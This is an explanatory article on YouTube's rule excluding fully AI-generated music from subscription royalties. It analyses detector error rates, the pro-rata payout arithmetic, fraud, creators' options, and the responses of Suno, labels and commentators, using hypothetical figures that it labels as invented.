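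In a second 2025 paper, *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, Afchar and colleagues explained where some of the traces come from. They proved mathematically that a common building block of generators produces small, regularly spaced peaks in the frequency spectrum. The peaks depend on the generator's architecture, not the music it was trained on. A simple detector based on these peaks exceeded 99% accuracy in several tests. The researchers also found the peaks in music from two commercial generators, Suno and Udio.

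This makes detection easier to defend in a dispute, because an engineer can point to the peaks instead of citing an unexplained score. It also partly explains why detectors have trouble with unfamiliar generators, since a system with a different architecture can leave different peaks, which the detector has to be trained to recognize.

The studies make it plausible that YouTube can recognise whole tracks from well-known generators with few mistakes. They do not establish YouTube's error rate, because YouTube may use other methods and checks a far more varied catalogue. YouTube has not published an error rate.

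### How many human recordings a small error could exclude

Suppose distributors deliver 1,000,000 tracks, of which 600,000 are human-made and 400,000 are fully AI-generated. This proportion is realistic for new music. Boles reports that Tidal, a rival streaming service, found that 43% of the tracks it received over 90 days were wholly AI-made. If YouTube's detector wrongly flagged 1% of the human-made tracks, and YouTube acted on every flag, it would exclude 6,000 human-made tracks from subscription royalties.

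Suppose also that the detector catches 95% of the fully AI tracks, or 380,000. YouTube would then exclude 386,000 tracks in all, and about 1.6% of them would be human recordings excluded by mistake.

The result changes when YouTube applies the same detector to a back catalogue. If the catalogue has 1,000,000 tracks, of which 990,000 are human-made and 10,000 are fully AI-generated, the detector wrongly flags 9,900 human recordings and correctly flags 9,500 generated ones, so slightly more than half of the exclusions are mistakes. The detector's error rates are the same, but the catalogue contains far more human recordings and far fewer generated ones.

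| Tracks checked | False-positive rate | Human-made tracks wrongly excluded | Fully AI tracks correctly excluded | Share of exclusions that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New deliveries, 600,000 of 1,000,000 human-made | 1% | 6,000 | 380,000 | 1.6% |
| New deliveries, 600,000 of 1,000,000 human-made | 0.1% | 600 | 380,000 | 0.2% |
| Back catalogue, 990,000 of 1,000,000 human-made | 1% | 9,900 | 9,500 | 51% |
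| Back catalogue, 990,000 of 1,000,000 human-made | 0.1% | 990 | 9,500 | 9.4% |

The error rates are invented, and YouTube's could be much lower. But even at 0.1%, nearly one in ten exclusions from the back catalogue would be wrong. YouTube could avoid most of these errors without a better detector. It could exempt any recording it received before song generators were available, since one received in 2015 cannot have come from Suno. It could also require a second signal, such as a watermark, before excluding an older track.

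Mixed tracks could instead increase the number of mistakes. Suppose 100,000 of the 600,000 tracks in the first example combine generated material with human performance, and the detector misclassifies one in ten of them as fully AI-generated. That adds 10,000 wrongful exclusions to the 5,000 among the other 500,000 tracks. The total rises from 6,000 to 15,000, and most of the people affected are artists whom Diab promised to protect.

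Errors may also cluster by artist. If a musician's production style or equipment causes the classifier to misjudge one song, it may well misjudge the rest of the album too. An average error rate of 1% could then mean that most artists lose nothing while a few lose the subscription income from nearly everything they have released.

KBY Technologies argues that a payout rule can tolerate some errors better than a ban, because listeners can still play a misclassified track. That is true for listeners, but the comparison is less clear for artists. Anyone who searches for a missing track will see that it is gone, whereas a missing payment may go unnoticed until somebody reads the royalty statement closely.

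### Correcting a wrong classification

For ordinary videos, the creator can usually correct a mistaken AI label without help. If YouTube applies a label automatically, it notifies the creator in YouTube Studio. To correct it, the creator opens the video's details, finds "AI use" under "Attributes" and selects "No". The notification stays in Studio until the creator updates the answer.

YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* lists AI labels as permanent on videos made with YouTube's own AI tools, such as Veo and Dream Screen, and on files that C2PA metadata marks as fully generative AI. YouTube's Help page is stricter and rules out changes to labels on any content with C2PA metadata, or on content that YouTube labelled after a manual review. A musician who makes a lyric video with Veo should therefore expect the AI label to stay, even if people performed the whole song.

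This procedure probably does not help with royalties. Music Business Worldwide reported that YouTube introduced automatic detection in May 2026 to find "significant photorealistic AI use", which concerns pictures. An Art Track is built from information that a distributor delivers, so the distributor normally has to correct that information. A label alone does not stop a video from earning money, so YouTube probably did not design the video correction to restore payments.

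YouTube has announced no appeal process for tracks that lose subscription royalties. Boles notes that the company has not explained how rights holders can contest a classification, and GeekRadar found no timetable for royalty appeals in Diab's post. YouTube also has not said that it will pay artists for months when it wrongly excluded their music. Labels and large distributors may have dispute terms in their confidential contracts, but independent artists cannot count on benefiting from them.

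Pro-rata division would make it awkward to back-pay a wrongly excluded track, because once YouTube has shared out a month's pool, the track's share has already gone to everyone else. YouTube would have to recover the money from them, take it from a later month's pool or pay it out of its own revenue. Using its own revenue would be the fairest, since the mistake would be YouTube's, and would give the company a financial reason to keep false positives low.

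For now, the artist should start by asking the distributor which AI category it sent for the recording, on which release and on what date. If the distributor sent the wrong category, it can deliver corrected metadata. At LabelGrid, a change after distribution triggers a new review and may briefly affect the track's availability, so an artist might prefer not to request one in the week of a release. If the declaration was right, the artist should ask the distributor to raise the matter with YouTube and find out whether YouTube reclassified the track, and on what evidence.

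Royalty statements can help reveal a problem if the distributor lists subscription and advertising income separately. If a song's subscription income drops to zero while subscribers are still playing it and its advertising income continues, exclusion is a likely explanation. If both fall, it is more likely that fewer people are listening.

### Records worth keeping

LabelGrid advises artists who made significant use of AI to record which tools they used, what people contributed and what permissions they have for the generated parts. It warns that it or a streaming service may ask for this. Artists who used no generator have reason to keep similar records, since a false positive can affect them too. The most useful are:

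- the dated project files from the recording software, with the separate vocal and instrumental tracks, including rejected takes
- the original output of any generator, so that a reviewer can hear what a person later added or changed
- a copy of each AI declaration, with the distributor's instructions as they stood on that day
- the ISRC and release identifier of every version of the song
- monthly statements from before and after the income changed

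Rejected takes may be the most persuasive item on the list. A finished vocal could have come from a generator, but a folder of repeated attempts at the same verse, with wrong entries and coughs, is strong evidence that a person sang it.

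## Calculating how much money moves to human artists

Recordings that stay in the subscription pool should earn slightly more once YouTube removes the fully AI tracks. The increase depends on how often subscribers played those tracks.

### The formula

Call the month's subscription pool R, the number of eligible plays N, and the plays of one artist's recordings n. Under pro-rata division, the artist's rights holders receive:

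R × n/N

Now suppose fully AI tracks account for a share *a* of all plays. If YouTube stops counting those plays and the pool stays the same size, N shrinks to N × (1 − a). The artist's rights holders then receive:

R × n/(N × (1 − a))

This is the old payment multiplied by 1/(1 − a). The factor does not depend on n, so the payment for every remaining recording rises by the same percentage, however popular the recording is.

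In a hypothetical pool of $10 million, fully AI tracks have 2% of plays and one artist has 0.1%. Before the exclusion, $10,000 goes to the artist's rights holders and $200,000 to the rights holders of the fully AI tracks. Afterwards, the artist has 0.1 of every 98 remaining plays, or about 0.102%, and the payment to the artist's rights holders rises to about $10,204.

| Fully AI share of plays (a) | Factor 1/(1 − a) | Money that fully AI tracks lose | Artist's new payment (was $10,000) |
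|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0101 | $100,000 | $10,101 |
| 3% | 1.0309 | $300,000 | $10,309 |
| 10% | 1.1111 | $1,000,000 | $11,111 |

Estimating the real sum requires both R and *a*, and YouTube has published neither. The $8 billion that YouTube reported paying the music industry includes advertising money, so it cannot substitute for R. For every $1 billion in the annual pool, each percentage point of plays that go to fully AI-generated music accounts for $10 million a year.

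### Why plays matter and uploads do not

The best public figures for *a* come from Deezer, which has run its own detector on new deliveries since the start of 2025. In October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Those tracks made up only 1–3% of streams.

The two figures are so far apart because deliveries include only new tracks, while listeners spread their streams over the whole catalogue, including decades of older music. Many new tracks also attract hardly any listeners.

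The formula uses only plays, so 50,000 unplayed uploads don't change any payment, while a single AI-generated song with 1% of all plays takes $100,000 from the example pool. With Deezer's share of streams, the formula shows that the exclusion raises artists' subscription income by between 1% and 3.1%. Using Deezer's 50% share of uploads instead would wrongly show that income doubling.

AI-generated music could account for a larger share of streams on YouTube than on Deezer. Deezer keeps every track it detects as AI-generated out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason for the low stream share. YouTube has cut back only its recommendations of low-quality AI music, so it can still recommend generated tracks it considers good.

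Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI track in their playlists. Fully AI music had evidently reached many listeners on other services, where Deezer's restrictions do not apply. The figure does not measure AI music's share of plays, though, because someone with one generated song among 2,000 counts the same as someone who listens to little else.

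YouTube's AI share could also be lower, because its music app includes official videos, Art Tracks and user uploads, and it advertises remixes, covers and concert footage that other services lack. Plays of this extra human-made material would dilute the AI share. But users can upload generated songs too, so the wider catalogue could push the share either way.

The only hint from inside YouTube is Diab's remark, relayed by Constantin, that the financial impact on artists so far was not significant. Diab presumably knows the real share, and the remark fits 1% or 2% better than 10%, but "significant" is vague. Until YouTube publishes a number, 1–3% is a reasonable range to calculate with, and it would give the artist in the example between $101 and $309 more.

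### How YouTube divides subscription money

YouTube tells its partners that it splits subscription revenue into two pools, one for music partners and one for everyone else. It divides the music pool by view counts and the other by watch time. These details may have changed, since the explanation uses YouTube Premium's former name, YouTube Red, and appears on a page about non-music reports.

Pages that use the current names describe a similar split. YouTube tells musicians that their share of membership fees depends on how often members watch, and tells video creators that theirs depends on how much members watch. It promises both groups most of the revenue but does not give the percentage.

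When someone posts a generated song as an ordinary video, YouTube may pay for it from the watch-time pool rather than the music pool. Excluding that video would leave more money for the other channels in the watch-time pool, such as cooking and gaming channels. Musicians benefit from an exclusion only if YouTube had been paying for the song from the music pool or moves the freed money there.

The pro-rata formula also matches the royalty reports that YouTube sends its partners. Google's *System-Managed Reports* defines one field for the subscription plays of a partner's own content and another for the plays of all music partners' content. These correspond to n and N. Another field contains the partner's pro-rata revenue after applying the percentage in its contract.

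Google also reports music's percentage of activity "per Country and Offer", where an offer is apparently a type of subscription. YouTube therefore seems to do the calculation separately for each country and type of subscription, so an artist's gain would depend on where the listeners live. Suppose an artist earns $8,000 in a country where fully AI-generated tracks get 1% of plays and $2,000 in a country where they get 6%. The exclusion would add about $81 in the first country and $128 in the second, even though the artist earns less there.

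### Whether all the money reaches other recordings

The $10,204 figure assumes that the excluded plays are removed from N and that R stays the same. If YouTube kept those plays in N but stopped paying for them, the artist would still receive $10,000 and YouTube would keep the other $200,000. That would be hard to reconcile with Diab's promise to human artists and with Google's definition of N, which covers only "monetized" views. A track that no longer earns subscription money should therefore drop out of N, though YouTube has not confirmed this.

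A less obvious problem is that R itself might shrink. The field for music's percentage of activity suggests that YouTube sets the size of the music pool by how much of its subscribers' viewing and listening is music. Suppose it has $40 million of fees to divide and music makes up 25% of activity, which gives a music pool of $10 million. The result for the artist then depends on how YouTube treats the fully AI plays when it measures activity:

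- If they still count as music, the pool stays at $10 million and the artist receives $10,204.
- If they drop out of both music and total activity, music's share falls to about 24.6%, and the artist receives about $10,050.
- If they stop counting as music but remain in total activity, music's share falls to 24.5% and the pool to $9.8 million. The artist receives $10,000, exactly as before, and the $200,000 goes to the non-music pool.

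In all three cases, YouTube could truthfully say that it had excluded fully AI tracks and kept none of the money. It has not said how it sets the size of the pool after the exclusion, and this may be the undisclosed detail that matters most to musicians.

A label whose contract guarantees a minimum payment may also gain nothing from the exclusion. Google's reports contain a figure based on minimum payments per subscriber, which it uses in a "greater-of" calculation. YouTube calculates both the pro-rata amount and the minimum, and pays whichever is larger. Suppose a label's pro-rata amount is $1,000,000 and its minimum is $1,050,000. Excluding 2% of plays raises the pro-rata amount to $1,020,408, but the label still receives $1,050,000. The benefit goes to YouTube, which now adds $29,592 to reach the minimum instead of $50,000.

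That example treats the minimum as a fixed sum. If a contract instead multiplies the minimum by the label's share of plays, the exclusion also raises the minimum, so the label gains. Google does not publish the rates or say which labels have such terms.

The exclusion may affect songwriters and performers differently. Google's *Financial Reports for Subscriptions* lists separate reports for labels and for music publishers, each with its own pro-rata and minimum-payment fields. YouTube could therefore exclude a generated recording from the labels' calculation but still count the song in the publishers' calculation.

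If the publishers' part of the month's money is $2 million, a songwriter whose works have 0.1% of plays earns $2,000. That rises to about $2,041 if YouTube also excludes fully AI tracks from this calculation. If it doesn't, the songwriter gains nothing, but the lyricist who had Suno perform a country ballad could keep earning the writer's share. YouTube has not said whether it excludes these tracks from the publishers' calculation.

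A label or large distributor could look for the change in its own reports by comparing revenue per play before and after December for the same country and subscription type, and checking whether the total for all music partners had dropped. Even then, a rise of 1–3% would be easy to miss among ordinary changes in prices, subscriber numbers and holiday listening. People without access to these reports cannot make the comparison.

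### Who receives the money

Royalties for every remaining recording rise by the same percentage, so most of the money goes to the catalogues that people already play most. The next table uses invented rights holders, the $10 million pool and a 2% share for fully AI tracks.

| Rights holder | Share of all plays | Payment before | Payment after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large label group | 30% | $3,000,000 | $3,061,224 | $61,224 |
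| The artist in the main example | 0.1% | $10,000 | $10,204 | $204 |
| An artist with a small following | 0.001% | $100 | $102.04 | $2.04 |
| A beginner | 0.00001% | $1 | $1.02 | $0.02 |

An artist whose label contract pays a 20% royalty is due about $41 of the $204 gain, and one who pays a distributor a 10% commission keeps about $184.

The exclusion raises human artists' royalties by the same percentage, regardless of how much generated music has hurt them. For example, a composer of quiet piano pieces might have earned $10,000 a month until half the listeners switched to generated background music. The exclusion would raise the composer's remaining $5,000 to $5,102. A pop star who lost no listeners would get the same percentage increase on a much larger sum. To compensate the composer for the loss, YouTube would have to work out whose plays the generated tracks had replaced, which is not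 part of the pro-rata formula.

For accounting purposes, the "human artists" in Diab's announcement are the owners of every track that remains in the pool. If YouTube takes "fully" literally, a generated song with one human percussion part receives the same 2.04% increase as a song performed entirely by people. Any fully AI track that YouTube fails to detect also receives the increase.

Wrongly excluding human-made tracks makes the gain to human artists look larger. Deezer reports that its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made tracks. If YouTube's detector matched that rate, and the flagged tracks were about as popular as the rest, wrongful exclusions would take less than $1,000 from human-made recordings in the example pool. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, the loss would be $98,000, about half of what the exclusion takes from the fully AI tracks. That money would also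 go to the remaining artists, so a higher payment per play does not by itself show that YouTube is applying the rule correctly.

### Separating out fraudulent streams

Fully AI tracks attract some of their money through streaming fraud, in which someone typically uploads many tracks, plays them with automated accounts and collects the royalties. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI tracks on its service in 2025 were fraudulent. It excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments, whether or not the music is AI-generated.

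Excluding fully AI tracks moves less money to human artists if a service already refuses to pay for fraudulent streams. Suppose 3,000 of every 100,000 streams on Deezer are of fully AI tracks, which is the top of Deezer's range. At a fraud rate of 85%, 2,550 of those are fake and 450 are genuine. Deezer put fraud across its whole catalogue at 8% of streams in 2025, which leaves 92,000 genuine streams. Fully AI tracks therefore account for about 0.5% of the streams Deezer pays for, or about 0.16% if they have 1,000 streams instead of 3,000.

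If YouTube were in the same position, the artist's payment would rise from $10,000 to between $10,016 and $10,049. This is a low estimate because it uses the highest fraud rate Deezer reported. It also combines 2025 fraud rates with the stream share Deezer reported in 2026. But it is consistent with Deezer's conclusion that AI music has a "minimal" effect on human artists' royalties on its platform.

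YouTube has some means of removing fake plays. The adjustments in Google's reports include a deduction for spam, which appears in advertising accounts as invalid activity. YouTube has not published how many subscription plays it discards as spam or how many of those were of fully AI-generated tracks. The December exclusion will move little money if YouTube already catches most fake plays, and more if it misses many. In the second case, part of the gain will be money that better fraud control should have recovered earlier.

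Excluding only fully AI tracks would miss most of the fraud in the example based on Deezer's figures. Of the 8,000 fraudulent streams, at most 2,550 were of fully AI tracks, so more than two-thirds were of other recordings. Someone running automated accounts on YouTube can also switch to partly AI tracks to avoid the exclusion.

### The effect of future uploads

The exclusion could be worth much more to human artists if fully AI-generated music takes a larger share of plays. Suppose that share grows from 2% to 10% while the pool and the number of plays of human-made music stay constant. The artist's payment would fall from $10,000 to about $9,184 without the exclusion, but would stay at $10,204 with it. The benefit to the artist would therefore grow from $204 to about $1,020, of which about $816 is a loss avoided.

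We can only guess whether the share would have grown so much. Deezer's count of AI tracks delivered has risen steadily, but the gap between its upload and stream figures shows that deliveries can multiply without accounting for much of the listening.

Ending payment removes one reason to upload thousands of generated tracks, and Boles argues that this is the main reason. But an uploader can usually send the same file through a distributor to many services at once, so YouTube's subscription pool is only one source of income. Generated tracks passed half of daily deliveries to Deezer in June 2026, although Deezer was already keeping them out of its recommendations and refusing to pay for fraudulent streams. If uploaders did stop, human artists' payments would change only to the extent that subscribers had been playing the generated tracks.

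The pool could also shrink if people who enjoy generated music cancelled their subscriptions. In the example, human artists would be worse off only if the pool shrank by more than 2%. That seems unlikely while subscribers can still play the tracks.

A more realistic threat to the gain is that uploaders could add token human parts to fully AI-generated tracks to make them eligible for royalties. If tracks that account for half of the excluded plays returned to the pool as partly AI tracks, the artist's payment would drop from $10,204 to $10,101.

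## Working out what a fully AI track can still earn

The exclusion moves money from people who release fully AI tracks to human artists. How much each of those people loses depends on who listens to their tracks. A play by a YouTube Music or Premium subscriber now earns nothing, because the track gets no share of the subscription pool and subscribers see no ads. A play by anyone else can still earn advertising revenue.

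| Source of income or exposure | Fully AI track after the change | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription royalties | Lost | Whether YouTube identifies the track as fully AI |
| Advertising revenue | Possible | The Partner Program's rules on content |
| Staying online | Yes | Whether the track breaks another rule, for example by imitating a participating singer's voice |
| Recommendations | Fewer for low-quality tracks | YouTube's judgement of quality |
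| Editorial playlists | Possible | Whether the track offers a creative new format |

### Advertising and the Partner Program

Fully AI-generated music can still be eligible for advertising revenue, so Stereogum's headline saying that YouTube "demonetizes" AI music goes too far. Diab told Flynn only that such music can potentially earn this revenue. According to Houghton, the tracks must comply with YouTube Partner Program policies against mass-produced, generic, repetitive or manipulative content.

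These policies are older than the December rule. The certification company AI CERTs reports that YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" policy to "inauthentic content" on 15 July 2025, and that mass-produced audio, including some output from AI generators, may be ineligible for advertising money.

None of Houghton's four adjectives refers to AI. A pianist who recorded the same four chords at a hundred tempos and posted each version separately could break the policy without using AI. Whether an AI-music channel complies therefore depends on how much its uploads differ and whether each offers something of its own. A channel has a good case if it posts one song a week, each with its own subject, lyrics and video, and a poor one if it posts thirty "relaxing piano" videos a week, all from one prompt and over the same still picture. Most AI-music channels probably fall between the two, and their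 owners can't be sure they comply until YouTube reviews them.

The Partner Program admits channels, while a release delivered by a distributor earns its money through that distributor. Houghton applies the condition to fully AI tracks in general, without explaining how YouTube would apply rules about a channel's content to a single delivered song. A distributor's own rules may also stop a track from earning before YouTube's apply. LabelGrid's block on fully AI tracks extends to Content ID, so its customers cannot collect money when somebody else uses such a song in a video.

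If YouTube already enforces its content policies well, a channel of near-identical generated videos earned nothing from the Partner Program before December and has no income there to lose under the new rule. Diab's complaint was about low-effort music, but among people who post ordinary videos, the loss may fall mostly on those who made some effort, because their channels still had Partner Program income. Delivered releases are different, because a mass uploader could earn subscription royalties on those through a distributor without running an eligible channel.

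### Recommendations and playlists

Advertising income also depends on whether people find the track. Suppose a song gets 60% of its plays from YouTube's recommendations, and YouTube halves those because it judges the song low-quality. The song loses 30% of its plays and, if the remaining listeners are similar to the lost ones, about 30% of its advertising income. A song that people reach mainly through links or searches would lose few plays.

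YouTube is developing a filter that would let listeners remove AI-generated music entirely, according to ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026). Fully AI tracks may soon lose more plays as a result, though the loss might be modest, since people who switch on the filter were unlikely to become devoted fans of generated songs. If YouTube bases the filter on the AI label, it will also hide labelled songs that are only partly AI-generated, and they would lose plays that still earn subscription royalties.

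Diab left editorial playlists, which YouTube Music's own editors put together, open to fully AI songs with a creative new format. He did not describe such a format in the remarks that Houghton relays. The exception is unlikely to help makers of conventional pop songs much, because a generated ballad that sounds like other ballads is hardly a new format.

A playlist placement also earns less money for a fully AI track than for any other. If a placement brings 100,000 plays, 70,000 of them from subscribers, a human recording earns something from all 100,000. A fully AI track gets only publicity from the subscriber plays and can earn money only from the other 30,000.

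### Two channels before and after the rule

In this invented example, two channels release only fully AI-generated music, and each earns $1,000 a month from YouTube. Channel A gets $800 from plays by paying subscribers and $200 from advertising, while Channel B gets $200 from plays by paying subscribers and $800 from advertising.

| Situation | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | $1,000 | $1,000 |
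| After the rule | $200 | $800 |
| After the rule, with 25% fewer plays | $150 | $600 |
| After the rule, if YouTube also ends the channel's advertising income | $0 | $0 |

Channel A loses 80% of its income and Channel B loses 20%, although they make the same kind of music and used to earn the same amount. To earn $1,000 again from advertising alone, Channel A would need five times its current advertising income, and Channel B would need a quarter more.

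Whether a real channel resembles Channel A or Channel B depends on its audience. Long mixes for sleep or study probably look more like Channel A, because people who want hours of uninterrupted music have the best reason to pay for a subscription. Those mixes are also among the most likely to seem repetitive to a reviewer, so their makers could lose both kinds of income. A comic song that spreads through shared links, mostly to people who don't subscribe, looks more like Channel B.

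The table assumes that the exclusion covers all of a channel's subscription income, but it is still uncertain whether that includes income from ordinary videos. If $300 of Channel A's subscription income came from delivered releases and $500 from ordinary videos, and YouTube excluded only the delivered releases, the channel would end up with $700 rather than $200. Checking the two sources separately can keep a channel owner from concluding too early that the business is finished.

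For small channels, the cost of the generator matters more than these percentages. Suno charges $10, $30 or $120 a month, as Faisal reports in *Suno Backs YouTube's AI-Music Crackdown With 'Human-Authored' Badges and Liner Notes* (2026). Someone on the $10 plan who earned $20 a month in subscription royalties and $5 from advertising used to make $15 after paying Suno, but now loses $5 a month without the royalties.

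### Choices for people who make AI music

Accepting the loss is the easiest response because nobody has to remake any tracks, and it is probably the right one for Channel B. The tracks stay online, and the channel keeps earning advertising money as long as it meets the content policies. Accepting the loss also suits the many people whose subscription royalties were always too small to matter to them.

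Trying to make up the difference by uploading more tracks is a worse idea. Uploading many similar tracks makes YouTube more likely to judge them mass-produced, which would end the advertising income too. Suno has also made this harder by limiting Pro plan users to 20 song downloads a month, according to RouteNote's *Suno announces 20 monthly downloads and new music industry models* (2026).

A maker can move a track out of the fully AI category by adding a substantial human performance. Singing the lead vocal or playing a main instrument over a generated backing makes the track partly AI, much like YouTube's own example. Suno's tools make this fairly practical. Sacra's *AI Music Ownership Versus Licensing*, an investment research note, describes users who generate a draft, separate it into stems (the individual vocal and instrumental parts), and fix the timing and arrangement. At that stage,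 someone could replace the generated voice with a recorded human one. Fixing only the timing and arrangement might leave the track fully AI.

Paying a singer to record a new vocal is easy to justify for a few songs and very hard for a large catalogue. Suppose the singer charges $200. If the song used to earn $50 a month from subscribers and the new version keeps that audience, the fee pays for itself in four months. At $2 a month, it takes more than eight years. The new version may not keep the audience, since it is a different recording and YouTube would list it separately. The old version stays fully AI and should still be declared as such.

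A real singer may improve the song, which is a better reason to take this route than the royalties. The singer could also own the performance, unlike the purely generated parts of a song, which can't be owned in the US.

The remaining choice is to earn money from the music outside the subscription pool. Sacra notes that Suno's paid plans include commercial rights and that users can put finished tracks into work for clients. A maker could write jingles for local shops or supply background music to a podcast, and charge a fee for each job regardless of how often the music is played. Copyright is again the weakness, because a competitor may be able to use the same generated jingle that a shop has paid for, and an honest supplier should tell the client this before taking the money.

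Makers can also use the music in their own videos. Diab wrote about excluding "tracks", so a travel film with a generated soundtrack is probably outside the rule, although YouTube has not confirmed how it distinguishes a music video from a video with music. The film would still have to meet the Partner Program's policies and be worth watching. This may be the most attractive option for someone who enjoys making films, but it is a different occupation from making music.

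### How Suno and AI musicians responded

Suno's customers make much of the music in question, but its co-founder and chief executive, Mikey Shulman, endorsed the rule in a blog post on Monday 7 December. "We agree with YouTube's decision," he wrote, adding that monetization should centre on rewarding human artistry and creativity, Faisal reports.

Shulman and YouTube agree only in part. Shulman argued that a song's ability to earn should depend on human effort and intention, not directly on the tool, according to IT之家's *人工智能企业Suno：音乐盈利模式应以奖励人类的艺术才华和创造力为核心* (2026), a Chinese report of the post. YouTube's examples suggest that its test is whether a person made any part of the finished recording. The songwriter with the country ballad would pass Shulman's test but probably fail YouTube's.

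Suno plans two features based on its own principle. The first is a "human-authored" badge that creators can attach to a track with a "minimum verifiable amount of human creativity", which Faisal says means more than one prompt. A track can qualify in Simple Mode if the user types a description and then edits the result with a second prompt, or in Custom Mode if the user supplies lyrics, style prompts and other settings. Suno says people make more than 80% of its songs in Custom Mode, so Faisal concludes that most tracks would qualify. He also cites a warning from the trade publication Music Ally that the music industry may not accept such a low threshold.

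Suno's badge conflicts with YouTube's example of a song that stays fully AI however many prompts went into it. Someone who asks for "upbeat summer pop" and then for a louder chorus could call the song human-authored on Suno but would have to declare it fully AI on YouTube. The badge is therefore not reliable evidence about a creator's royalties. If YouTube adopted Suno's standard, the exclusion would reach only a small minority of Suno's songs, and it is hard to see why the labels would have lobbied for that.

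The second feature, Suno Liner Notes, is more promising. It will give creators a private, read-only link documenting the human work behind a song, which they can choose to share with a streaming service, distributor or collaborator. Suno expects to release both features within weeks, but Faisal cautions that no service has to accept either as proof. For a song made only with prompts, the notes would document the kind of work that YouTube already disregards. They could help a musician who sang over a Suno backing and whom YouTube misclassified, if the notes show which parts came from outside the generator.

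Suno's principle has some merit, since YouTube's rule appears to favour a single tambourine take over that songwriter's month of work. But to measure effort, YouTube would have to rely on logs from the company that sold the generator, and people could pad those logs by clicking the button repeatedly. A test based on the sounds is cruder, but a third party has some chance of checking it.

Suno also has commercial reasons to support the rule while seeking a generous definition of human work. Faisal points out that some customers may question their monthly fee if the songs they make cannot earn royalties elsewhere. Suno is also fighting lawsuits from several labels, publishers and musicians over its training data, and it has licensing deals with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe. Warner was among the companies that lobbied for the exclusion, so open opposition would have been awkward. Shulman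 had already promised to build responsibly in an August post, *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (2026), which presents Suno as a way for far more people to experience the joys of making music, and people who use it for that purpose lose nothing when royalties stop.

Suno's view should not be taken as its users' view, which is much harder to establish. Neither Flynn's article on the rule nor Faisal's on Suno quotes anyone who releases fully AI music. Jack Righteous' *YouTube AI Policy for Suno Music Creators*, a guide for Suno users from before December, shows one attitude to disclosure. It advises creators to treat disclosure as a part of trust, not a source of shame, and suggests the line "Created with Suno AI, selected and edited with human direction". That is a fair thing to tell listeners, but selecting a generated song and trimming it would probably not earn back the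 subscription royalties.

Other companies stand to lose different amounts. Suno's rival Udio no longer lets users own what they generate, and Sacra describes the result as a walled garden, in which a song has little value outside Udio. Users who cannot release their songs on YouTube have no royalties there to lose. Distributors that take a commission on fully AI tracks will lose their share of the excluded royalties, while those that charge a flat fee will lose money only if customers stop uploading.

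## Weighing the responses of labels, artists and commentators

Universal Music Group, which gains from the exclusion, gave it the warmest welcome. Its chief digital officer, Michael Nash, called it "a very meaningful step" in a statement that YouTube printed in its announcement. YouTube also quoted the reggaeton artist Daddy Yankee and Jonathan Strauss, chief executive of Create Music Group, but neither mentions payouts. Daddy Yankee writes only about the voice tool, which he says lets artists "keep control over what is truly theirs". Strauss praises YouTube's "commitment to innovation" in general terms. His quote directly follows the paragraph on payouts in Diab's post, so readers could easily mistake it for an endorsement of the rule.

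Nash's full statement, which Stereogum published, goes further than the part YouTube used. He says artists and songwriters are why fans subscribe and stay, and that what they earn "should better reflect the value their music creates". He also wants the same leadership from every platform. Universal therefore seems to regard the exclusion as a standard for other services to meet, and it still wants better pay from streaming.

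Universal has about 35% of the recorded-music market, according to a court filing cited in *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026). If it had the same share of the remaining plays in YouTube's subscription pool, it would collect about $70,000 of every $200,000 that fully AI tracks lose. Nash could still be right, but his approval is little evidence of whether the rule is fair to anyone else.

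The evidence of Sony's and Warner's views is less direct. Boles reports that both back the voice tool. Houghton says they were among the labels that lobbied for the exclusion, and that rights holders praised the announcement. They evidently wanted the rule, but the lobbying does not show whether they are satisfied with its terms.

Flynn, Boles and Stereogum quote no musicians' union, songwriters' organisation or independent-label body on the payout rule. These groups have the most questions to raise. Songwriters don't know whether YouTube will still pay the publisher's share when it excludes a recording, and independent artists have no major label to argue for them if YouTube misclassifies their work. The coverage dates from the first few days, so these groups' absence doesn't mean they agree with the rule.

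### Whether subscription money should follow what people play

Diab and Nash both reason that fans pay for human artists, so the money should go to those artists. But some subscribers play and like generated songs. The Murmur song that won a Korean music show in November had a melody and vocals from Suno. If YouTube classed such a hit as fully AI, subscribers could play it millions of times and none of their fees would reach the people behind it.

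Pro-rata division complicates both positions because it never sent subscribers' money specifically to the music they played. Suppose Ana and Ben each contribute $6 a month to the pool. Ana plays 100 human recordings, and Ben plays 300 fully AI-generated tracks by leaving sleep music running. The table compares three ways of dividing their $12.

| Method | Human recordings receive | Fully AI tracks receive |
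|---|---|---|
| Pro rata, counting all plays | $3 | $9 |
| Pro rata, excluding fully AI tracks | $12 | $0 |
| Each fee goes to what that subscriber played | $6 | $6 |

Under the old method, half of Ana's fee pays for music she never played, which supports Diab's complaint that money is leaving human artists. The exclusion fixes this by sending Ben's whole fee to recordings he never played. That is just as hard to defend if Ben knowingly chose the generated music. The third method, often called user-centric payment, would protect Ana's favourite artists without overriding Ben's choice.

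YouTube can reasonably reply that user-centric payment would change what every rights holder earns, including those with no connection to AI, and would probably require YouTube to renegotiate its contracts. User-centric payment would also keep paying people who fill sleep playlists with thousands of tracks that cost almost nothing to make, even if listeners like Ben barely notice what is playing. The exclusion is easier to justify as a quick fix for pro-rata division than as a principle about whose music deserves money.

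William Hughes takes a harsher view in The A.V. Club's *YouTube is reportedly about to demonetize AI-generated music*, arguing that streaming already made artists produce relentlessly for very little, which left the business wide open to anyone selling automated music. The exclusion doesn't change those conditions, since YouTube still divides the pool by plays and an artist with few plays still earns very little.

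### Whether the test should be the tool or the effort

Judging by YouTube's examples, eligibility for subscription royalties depends on whether a person made part of the recording. Diab justified the exclusion by pointing to "low-effort music", but the rule as reported does not measure effort. Diab's defence of Lyria users also makes clear that the rule doesn't penalise the use of AI tools as such.

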